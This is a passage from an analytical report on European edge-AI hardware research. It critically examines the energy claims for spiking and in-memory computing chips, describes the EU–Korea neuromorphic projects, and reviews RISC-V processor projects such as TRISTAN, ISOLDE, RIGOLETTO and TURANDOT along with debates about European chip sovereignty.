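A spiking network also needs several time steps for each input. If a neuron fires in 10% of steps, a network that takes 10 steps uses each of its connections once on average and keeps the 40% saving. With 20 steps, it uses 709 femtojoules per connection, more than the ordinary network. The ordinary accelerator can also share one memory read among several calculations, which is harder with irregular pulses.

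Measurements on real hardware are more encouraging. *A Spiking Neural Network Decoder for Implantable Brain Machine Interfaces* (2024) compares a spiking and a non-spiking network on GAP9, a conventional RISC-V microcontroller, at 150 megahertz and 0.65 volts. The spiking network used 1.88 microjoules per inference and the non-spiking network used 10.69. Skipping silent neurons cut the spiking network's energy from 3.90 to 1.88 microjoules, so much of its advantage came from other differences between the networks.

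*Keeping Inference in the Radio* (2026) describes a similar test on an FPGA, for recognising people's activities from radio signals. The spiking design used 0.38 microjoules per inference, against 1.29 for a conventional accelerator with on-off inputs and 2.88 for a more demanding conventional version. However, these figures exclude idle power, which matters most in the same quiet conditions that favour spiking designs. With one inference every 1.73 seconds, the spiking calculations averaged 0.2 microwatts, while the FPGA drew at least 33 milliwatts when idle, over 100,000 times as much. A custom chip would draw far less when idle, but even the 30 microwatts that Tang and colleagues estimated for leakage in one SENECA core would be about 150 times the power of those calculations.

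For the same reason, the energy per operation depends heavily on how fast a chip runs. The research chip ODIN used 12.7 picojoules per operation at full speed but 54 picojoules at the speed of biological neurons, according to the survey *Bottom-up and top-down approaches for the design of neuromorphic processing systems* (2021).

Many of the larger efficiency claims depend on weak comparisons. In *A Time-Multiplexed Spiking Neural Network Accelerator with Pipelined Readout for FPGA Inference* (2026), the spiking design is about 26,000 times as efficient as a processor running unoptimised code, but only 75 times as efficient once the code is optimised. *SpikeAD* (2026) uses a common method that counts only arithmetic, not memory or data movement. *Toward On-Chip Training of Spiking Neural Networks for Dense Event-Based Vision* (2026) instead uses figures from manufactured chips: 23.6 picojoules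 per spiking operation on Intel's Loihi and about 20 per conventional operation on the accelerator Eyeriss. With these figures, the spiking network is still 8.7 times more efficient, but this assumes a firing rate of 10%, and the two chips come from different manufacturing generations.

Analogue memory cells can drift, which causes errors in the output. If the 30 µS cell in the 2×2 example drifted to 27 µS, the first column's output would be 6% too low. More accurate converters distinguish finer steps but use more energy and space. In the simulated analogue chip of *Memristor-Based Spiking Neural Network Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Task* (2026), the circuits that add up the currents and compare them with a threshold use 98% of the energy. The design still needs 12.7 times less energy per spike than a digital one, but both figures come from models.

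Soliman, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023) report an efficiency of 885.4 TOPS/W in *First demonstration of in-memory computing crossbar using multi-level Cell FeFET*. Three of them also wrote papers credited to ANDANTE on the same kind of memory. Makers of conventional edge accelerators typically advertise between a few and a few tens of TOPS/W, and the StorAIge project's target was 10. But the FeFET design multiplies 2-bit numbers, and an 8-bit multiplication takes 16 of these operations, which reduces the figure to about 55 TOPS/W at best.

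The evidence is also less complete than the title suggests, because the researchers manufactured and measured only individual cells, each with an external resistor, and simulated the 32 by 32 array. In simulation, the design recognised 96.6% of handwritten digits, a loss of less than two percentage points. It reached 91.5% on a set of small colour images, but they tested only several layers of the network for that task. The output became less accurate as more cells in a column switched on. The memory cell is promising, but its efficiency is not comparable with that of a finished accelerator.

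Training is a problem mainly for spiking networks. The usual method calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, but a small change in a spiking neuron's input usually doesn't change whether it fires. Researchers either treat the pulse as a smooth curve during training or train an ordinary network and convert it. Both methods work, though the first needs a lot of memory to keep track of all the time steps. In-memory chips can use ordinary networks, and Soliman and colleagues needed no extra training.

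On small tasks with sparse signals, spiking networks can cut the energy used for calculation by a factor of roughly three to six compared with conventional networks on the same hardware. This saving is valuable for an implant if its idle power is low. Neither TEMPO nor ANDANTE has published a comparable measurement of a complete in-memory computing system.

### The 2024 call with South Korea

In February 2024, the Chips JU and South Korea's National Research Foundation opened a joint call on neuromorphic computing and heterogeneous integration (combining different kinds of chips or materials in one device). The EU set aside €6 million, less than 3% of its budget for that year's research calls. Korea contributed 8.4 billion won, according to PIC Magazine's *DGIST leads joint original semiconductor research with the EU*, so the total for the four projects was roughly €12 million.

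Under the rules in the Chips JU's *Appendix 3*, the JU pays 100% of the European partners' eligible costs, even for large companies, and no participating state has to contribute. This avoids the co-funding problems of the larger calls. Three European and three Korean experts ranked the proposals together. Projects should end at TRL 2 to 4, so a successful one would produce a laboratory prototype at most.

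ViTFOX is building in-memory hardware for vision transformers, a type of neural network that analyses images. According to Fraunhofer IPMS's *ViTFOX project unites 8 partners from Europe and Korea*, the European partners are working on ferroelectric tunnel junctions, whose resistance depends on their polarisation, and the Korean partners on three-dimensional FeRAM. CORDIS's *Vision transformers with ferroelectric oxides* lists targets of over 50 TOPS/W for a circuit simulator and over 30 TOPS/W, with accuracy above 90%, for the two physical demonstrators. *ViTFOX project*, on the trade site elektroniknet, gives the higher figure as the project's target.

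By January 2026, a factory had made ViTFOX's control circuits on an old 500-nanometre process, which is good enough for a first test. The partners were stacking a FeRAM array on top of the circuits. They had also built a test board and confirmed that its power supply worked, but had not yet measured a neural network running on the memory.

NEHIL applies neuromorphic computing to lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and aims to halve the power needed for object recognition. One design uses FeFETs for in-memory computing. The other uses a photonic "reservoir", a fixed optical network that mixes incoming signals in many ways. Engineers train only the final stage, which makes training much easier. According to CORDIS's *Neuromorphic-Enhanced Heterogeneously-Integrated FMCW LiDAR*, the partners have made the photonic chip, shown that it can correct optical distortion, and demonstrated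 FeFETs made at low temperature. The lidar itself was still in simulation and component design, and the report gives no measured power saving.

ENERGIZE is the most exploratory of the four. Its partners want to make memory cells from two-dimensional materials, which are one or a few atoms thick, grow these materials across whole wafers and connect the cells in grids for both training and inference. Their plan on CORDIS also includes standard benchmarks for such devices. The project runs until September 2027, according to RWTH Aachen's *ENERGIZE*, and has not yet published a measured result for a complete array.

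The HAETAE project, coordinated by Miltiadis Moralis, is developing a chip that uses light to multiply and add. Its weights are stored in tiny mechanical structures that hold their position without power, and it is meant for transfer learning, which adapts an already trained network to a new task. Photonics21's *Chips to cut AI energy use being developed* (2026) forecasts up to ten times better energy efficiency, which has yet to be demonstrated. The targets on CORDIS are less than 19 femtojoules per combined multiplication and addition, and about 4.1 quadrillion of these operations per second. A chip that just met both targets would draw about 78 watts, far too much for most edge devices. The planned uses are mostly in data centres: detecting cyberattacks, running language models and processing signals in optical links.

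## RISC-V processors and open chip designs

An edge AI chip usually needs an ordinary processor as well as an accelerator. The processor controls the accelerator and runs the rest of the software. The joint undertakings have favoured RISC-V for this role, above all in cars. In its 2024 and 2025 calls, the Chips JU set aside €100 million of EU money for RISC-V car processors.

### Open instruction set, open core, open chip

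An instruction set is the list of commands a processor can carry out, such as "add these two numbers", and the bit pattern for each. A program compiled for one instruction set will not run on a processor that uses another. RISC-V is an open instruction set, so anyone may build a processor that uses it. The designer can still keep the design secret and charge for it, as Codasip and MIPS do with their RISC-V cores.

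An open-source core is a design whose owner has published the code that describes its circuits. One example is CVA6, which began at ETH Zürich and can run Linux. Any company can download it, change it and try it on an FPGA. Some cores are only partly open. The Swedish company Gaisler publishes a basic version of its NOEL-V core but sells the fault-tolerant version for spacecraft.

In a fully open chip, the core and everything around it would be public, including the memory controller, the analogue circuits, the final layout and the factory's process design kit. Factories usually share these kits only under a confidentiality agreement, so chips with open cores are rarely fully open.

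Luca Benini, a leading developer of open cores, says in slides published by PULP Platform that open hardware requires an open instruction set. This is true in practice, because the owner of a closed instruction set can stop others from publishing processors that use it. But an open instruction set does not guarantee open hardware, since a company can keep the entire design of a RISC-V chip secret.

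### How a custom instruction reaches an AI accelerator

RISC-V leaves some instruction codes free for designers to define. Bosch used this freedom in a radar demonstrator for TRISTAN, which connects an AI accelerator to a CVA6 core through an interface called CV-X-IF. The interface works roughly as follows:

1. CVA6 fetches an instruction and finds that it cannot carry it out itself.
2. It offers the instruction to the accelerator, along with input values from its registers, the small stores that hold the numbers in use.
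3. The accelerator accepts the instruction or rejects it. If it rejects it, the core reports an error.
4. The core confirms that the program really needs the instruction, because processors often start work before they know which way a program will branch.
5. The accelerator calculates the result, and the core writes it to a register and carries on.

If one 64-bit register holds eight 8-bit radar values and another holds eight weights, a single custom instruction could multiply all eight pairs and add up the products. Ordinary instructions might need eight multiplications and seven additions, plus extra steps to unpack the numbers.

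Designers can also attach an accelerator to the chip's general data connection. The core then writes a command to the accelerator and waits for a signal that the work is done. This suits large jobs, such as a whole neural network layer, but the overhead is too high for an operation that takes only a few clock cycles.

A custom instruction is of little use unless the compiler supports it. TRISTAN's software team wrote a tool to help add this support, according to CORDIS's *Together for RISc-V Technology and ApplicatioNs*. An engineer describes the new instruction once, and the tool generates a formal model of it, a set of tests and the files required by LLVM, a widely used compiler framework.

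The Eclipse Foundation, whose OpenHW Foundation maintains CVA6, praises Bosch's design for speeding up a specific application "without sacrificing software compatibility". That is true for existing RISC-V programs, which still run on the chip, but a program that uses the radar instructions will not run on a RISC-V chip without the same accelerator. The Eclipse Foundation gives no speed or energy figures for the demonstrator.

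Bosch's other contribution, a real-time version of CVA6 added to the public code, may be useful to more people. It has memories right beside the core that take a predictable time to access, which is important for a processor that has to react within a deadline.

### TRISTAN: a catalogue and one new chip

TRISTAN, an Innovation Action with 46 partners, began in December 2022. It cost €54.4 million, according to aicas' *TRISTAN*, and the University of Bologna puts the EU's contribution at €15.6 million, or 29% of the total. Three NXP companies and two Bosch companies account for more than a quarter of the costs listed in the University of Bologna's *TRISTAN*. The project was due to end in November 2025 but ran about six months longer.

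In January 2026, the partners opened the Unified RISC-V IP Access Platform, a catalogue of RISC-V processor cores, peripherals and tools from TRISTAN, ISOLDE and other European projects. A task group with members from TRISTAN and ISOLDE oversees it, and REBECCA, RIGOLETTO and Scale4Edge are joining, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *The OpenHW Foundation unveils the first industry-ready RISC-V ecosystem*. Each project will maintain its own entries, which addresses the common problem of research results going unmaintained once the grant ends.

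Each design in the catalogue has its own licence, so being listed does not mean a design is free to use. In a copy from June 2024, TRISTAN still listed several designs as unfinished and their licences as undecided. The Eclipse Foundation now describes the contents as verified and ready for industry, but it is hardly neutral, since it hosts the catalogue and was a paid partner in the project. A company that wants to put one of the cores in a car would still have to repeat much of the checking.

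The demonstrators had reached very different stages by mid-2026.

| Demonstrator | Partners | Core | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for industrial equipment | Leonardo | CV32E40P | Simulator |
| Cloud-connected car computer | aicas, SYSGO | CVA6 | FPGA |
| Tracing tool for finding faults in programs | Accemic | RISC-V core | FPGA |
| WearGreen, for wearable devices | CEA, Antmicro, TU Darmstadt | CVA6 | Chip taped out |
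| Software-defined car radio | NXP | CV32E40X | Prototype, continues in RIGOLETTO |
| Radar with AI accelerator | Bosch | CVA6 | Demonstrator, production use of the core planned |

Bosch comes closest to a planned product. It wants to use CVA6 in a production car system and qualify it under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, but the Eclipse Foundation calls this a "long-term ambition" and gives no date.

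WearGreen is the most interesting of these for edge AI. Its designers want a battery-powered device to run Linux on a few tens of milliwatts. They combined CVA6 with a controller for LPDDR4X, a low-power memory common in phones, and made the controller "as-open-source-as-possible". They sent the 22-nanometre design to the factory in early 2026 and expected the chips soon after the project ended. There is still no public report that the chips have arrived or work. The first measurements should show whether the power target was realistic with external memory.

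### ISOLDE: faster cores, but no final report

ISOLDE began in May 2023 with the more difficult task of bringing faster processors close to industrial use. Its partners worked on superscalar, multicore versions of CVA6 and NOEL-V. A superscalar core can start more than one instruction per clock cycle. According to CORDIS's *High Performance, Safe, Secure, Open-Source Leveraged RISC-V Domain-Specific Ecosystems*, the project had 37 partners in nine countries, and its application areas were cars, space, smart homes and cellular devices for the internet of things.

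The partners aimed for at least TRL 7, a prototype that works in its real environment, for the "vast majority" of their building blocks. According to HiPEAC's *High Performance, Safe, Secure, Open-Source Leveraged RISC-V Domain-Specific Ecosystems*, industrial products are also expected to use the components two years after the project ends. Thales' *How European collaboration is driving an open source revolution* gives 2026 as the date for TRL 7, so the products should appear by about 2028.

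Progress up to April 2025 was modest for such a target. The partners had chosen FPGA boards, defined the demonstrators and begun to build them, but were worried that a complete design might not fit on a single FPGA. Romania's funding agency paid late, which delayed the Romanian partners' work on software and tools. The other partners could not easily make up for the delay because the demonstrators needed software from several countries. A larger co-funding problem of the same kind caused the 2025 topic on vehicle engineering to fail.

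In November 2025, the software company SYSGO reported demonstrations for cars, space and the internet of things in *ISOLDE Project Demonstrates Advancements in European Open-Source RISC-V* (2025). The consortium has not published a final report, and the number of building blocks that reached TRL 7 is unknown. FPGA demonstrators could meet the definition of TRL 7 in some cases, since spacecraft often fly with FPGAs, but they would be much weaker evidence that a car processor had reached that level.

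### RIGOLETTO: a shared platform for cars

A conventional car has dozens of small computers, each for one function, such as the brakes or the windows. Carmakers want to replace them with a few powerful central computers, partly because their software is easier to update. RIGOLETTO's partners want to supply designs for the processor cores, AI accelerators and memory systems in these central computers, and for the connections between them. In their plan, reproduced in CORDIS's *Driving the future of automotive electronics*, they expect the software in a vehicle to grow tenfold in five years, to a billion lines of code by 2030.

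The German chipmaker Infineon coordinates the project, which began in July 2025 and should end in June 2028. It came from a 2024 focus topic with €20 million in EU funding and one expected grant, according to Ideal-ist's *Topic 2 Focus topic on "High Performance RISC-V Automotive Processors supporting SDV"*. If the EU pays the same share as in TRISTAN, the project will cost about €70 million.

The RIGOLETTO consortium probably has 64 partners. The Eclipse Foundation's *RIGOLETTO* gives 72, which may include affiliated companies. KIT's *RIGOLETTO* and Arteris' *Advancing Europe's Automotive Innovation Ecosystem*, which describes a consortium meeting in July 2026, both give 64 in total. CORDIS lists 64 participants besides Infineon but marks some of them as having left.

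Arteris reports that after its first year, RIGOLETTO was moving from defining the architecture to implementing it in silicon. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) is working on an AI accelerator that, much like Bosch's, connects to the processor through custom instructions. KIT is also working on software that automatically divides an AI model between the processor and the accelerator.

### One bidder for €80 million

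The Chips JU opened the 2025 call on car processors before RIGOLETTO started. It offered €80 million of EU money, four times as much as for RIGOLETTO, and asked for manufactured chips at TRL 7 to 8. At the funding rates of 25% to 35% in the call text, €80 million would support a project costing roughly €230 million to €320 million.

Applicants had to aim for a petaOPS, or 1,000 trillion operations per second (TOPS), in demonstrators that run inside a vehicle. If a car can supply the chips with 50 watts, they must achieve 20 TOPS/W in practice, before counting the energy for external memory. The JU did not specify how many bits each number must have, so applicants could reach the target more easily with 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia already advertises about 1,000 TOPS for its Thor car computer. The JU also wanted the results to match the best in the world when the project ends, and by then a petaOPS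 will probably not be enough.

The call received only one proposal, which won. The project is almost certainly TURANDOT. The University of Tübingen's *TURANDOT* describes it as a Chips JU project for RISC-V car processors of up to a petaOPS, with seven silicon demonstrators. It has 42 partners from 12 countries and will last four years, according to Design & Reuse's *Arteris Advances RISC-V Automotive Computing Through TURANDOT Collaboration*. The partners held their kick-off meeting in Granada in early November 2026, so the project should run until about late 2030. The call allowed at most 35 participants, so the count of 42 may include affiliates, or the JU may have relaxed the limit.

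Companies may have been interested even though there was only one bid. The JU wanted a common European platform and told applicants to include chipmakers, carmakers, their main suppliers and promising small firms. Once Europe's large car chip companies had agreed to work together, hardly enough others were left to form a rival team. Cooperation also makes sense because designing an advanced chip is very expensive, and several incompatible European platforms would each have struggled to attract software developers.

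But the JU could not compare TURANDOT with an alternative, so evaluators could not tell whether another proposal would have done more with the money. They could only decide whether TURANDOT met the minimum scores of 3 out of 5 on each of three criteria and 10 out of 15 overall. The same companies also tend to return. Infineon, Bosch and NXP were all in TRISTAN and are all in RIGOLETTO, so a newcomer would have to compete with firms that already know the earlier designs and each other.

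The JU could have introduced competition within the project, for instance by having two teams design rival accelerators and funding only the better one for the final chip. The call text does require performance targets benchmarked against competitors outside the EU. If TURANDOT publishes its benchmark results, including poor ones, they would partly make up for the lack of a rival bid.

Even with one consortium, TURANDOT faces a coordination challenge because it has to build on the packaging methods of a separate €20 million project from the same year's calls. That project should combine several small chips, or chiplets, in one package. The two projects must align their schedules and share intellectual property. CHASSIS, which CEA-List describes as Europe's first initiative for an open automotive chiplet platform, works on the same subject, but it is unclear whether TURANDOT depends on it.

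### Does RISC-V make Europe independent?

Many supporters of these projects believe that RISC-V can free Europe from dependence on foreign chip technology. Jean-Roch Coulon of the French electronics company Thales argues in Mobility Engineering's *How European Collaboration is Driving an Open Source Revolution* that Europe needs TRISTAN for sovereignty in chip hardware. Osman Unsal of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center makes a similar case for DARE, a supercomputer project funded by a different joint undertaking, in eeNews Europe's *€240m DARE project for AI RISC-V chiplets*. The argument holds only if no one can cut off Europe's access to the standard, and if Europe can design competitive processors with it and has access to design tools, software and factories.

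The RISC-V licence allows anyone to keep using the published versions of the standard, and RISC-V International, the association that maintains it, moved to Switzerland to remain neutral. Companies that use the rival Arm instruction set have less protection. In October 2024, Arm threatened to cancel the licence under which Qualcomm designs its own Arm processors, though it later withdrew the threat. RISC-V designers could face a similar threat only from a company that sells them a commercial core.

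Governments could still interfere with the people who develop the standard. In 2023, the US politicians Marco Rubio and Michael McCaul called for limits on American work on RISC-V because they feared it was helping China. Such limits could delay new versions, but European companies could keep using the existing ones.

**Processor design.** Europe is strong in small processors. Infineon has almost 29% of the world market for car microcontrollers, according to heise online's *RISC-V for cars*, and in November 2026 it unveiled its first RISC-V family, the AURIX RC1. Liu (2026) reports in *Infineon's first RISC-V automotive MCU is built for a decade-plus production run* that the family will range from very small controllers to real-time vehicle computers and robot controllers. Infineon took part in TRISTAN, but it is unclear whether the RC1 contains anything from the project.

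Europe has not yet shown that it can compete in high-performance AI processors. European companies have no RISC-V car chip in the same class as Thor, and TURANDOT will need several years to build one. Companies are free to use the open standard to design such a chip, but they still need the engineers and money to do it.

**Design tools.** Engineers design nearly all advanced chips with software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, and all three companies develop much of it in the United States. In May 2025, the US government restricted sales of this software to China, then lifted the restrictions about five weeks later. Europe is a much less likely target, but the restrictions showed that a country can have an open instruction set and still lose access to the software it needs to design chips with it. The €37 million that DQIndia reports for open-source design tools is a useful start,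 but it is small compared with the around $2 billion a year that Synopsys alone spends on research and development.

SYSGO has moved its PikeOS hypervisor, which keeps critical programs separate from others on the same processor, to the RISC-V core CVA6. This is progress because commercial users need software with support and safety certificates. Carmakers also have huge amounts of code written for other processors. Jamie Broome of Codasip, which sells RISC-V cores, says in eeNews Europe's *Embedded RISC-V CHERI core for automotive* that trust is the "key challenge" in the car industry. In 2018, Arm put up a website to warn of RISC-V's hidden costs, weak software support and possible fragmentation. Arm had a commercial interest in making these criticisms and soon took the site down, but fragmentation is still a reasonable concern.

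Manufacturing is the weakest part. European factories can make microcontrollers and chips at 22 nanometres, such as WearGreen. A competitive petaOPS chip will almost certainly need a much more advanced process, and the leading supplier is TSMC in Taiwan. A European design based on an open standard would then still depend on a factory outside Europe.

The projects are not purely European either. Arteris, which is coordinating the French partners in TURANDOT, is based in California. Quintauris, the host of the kick-off meeting, is a joint venture whose founders include Qualcomm as well as Bosch, Infineon and NXP. Such partners bring experience, but they make it harder to present the result as independent of foreign companies.

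Wasson (2026), of the processor company MIPS, argues more modestly and more convincingly in *For Automakers, RISC-V Isn't Just About Ownership* that carmakers should value RISC-V mainly for the choice of suppliers and the chance to reuse software. Sherwood (2026), in *5 Ways Automakers Lose Control of Software*, likewise argues that open standards can give carmakers back some control. Both work for companies that stand to gain from a switch to RISC-V, but their claim requires only that a carmaker have a second supplier whose chip can run the same programs, not that Europe make everything itself.

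For software to move between suppliers' chips, the suppliers have to agree on which optional parts of RISC-V to support. Quintauris has published a common profile, RT-Europa, for real-time car processors. Custom instructions make software harder to move. If a carmaker's radar software relies on the custom instructions in Bosch's accelerator, the carmaker cannot switch suppliers without rewriting that part of the code, even if the new supplier's chip is also RISC-V.
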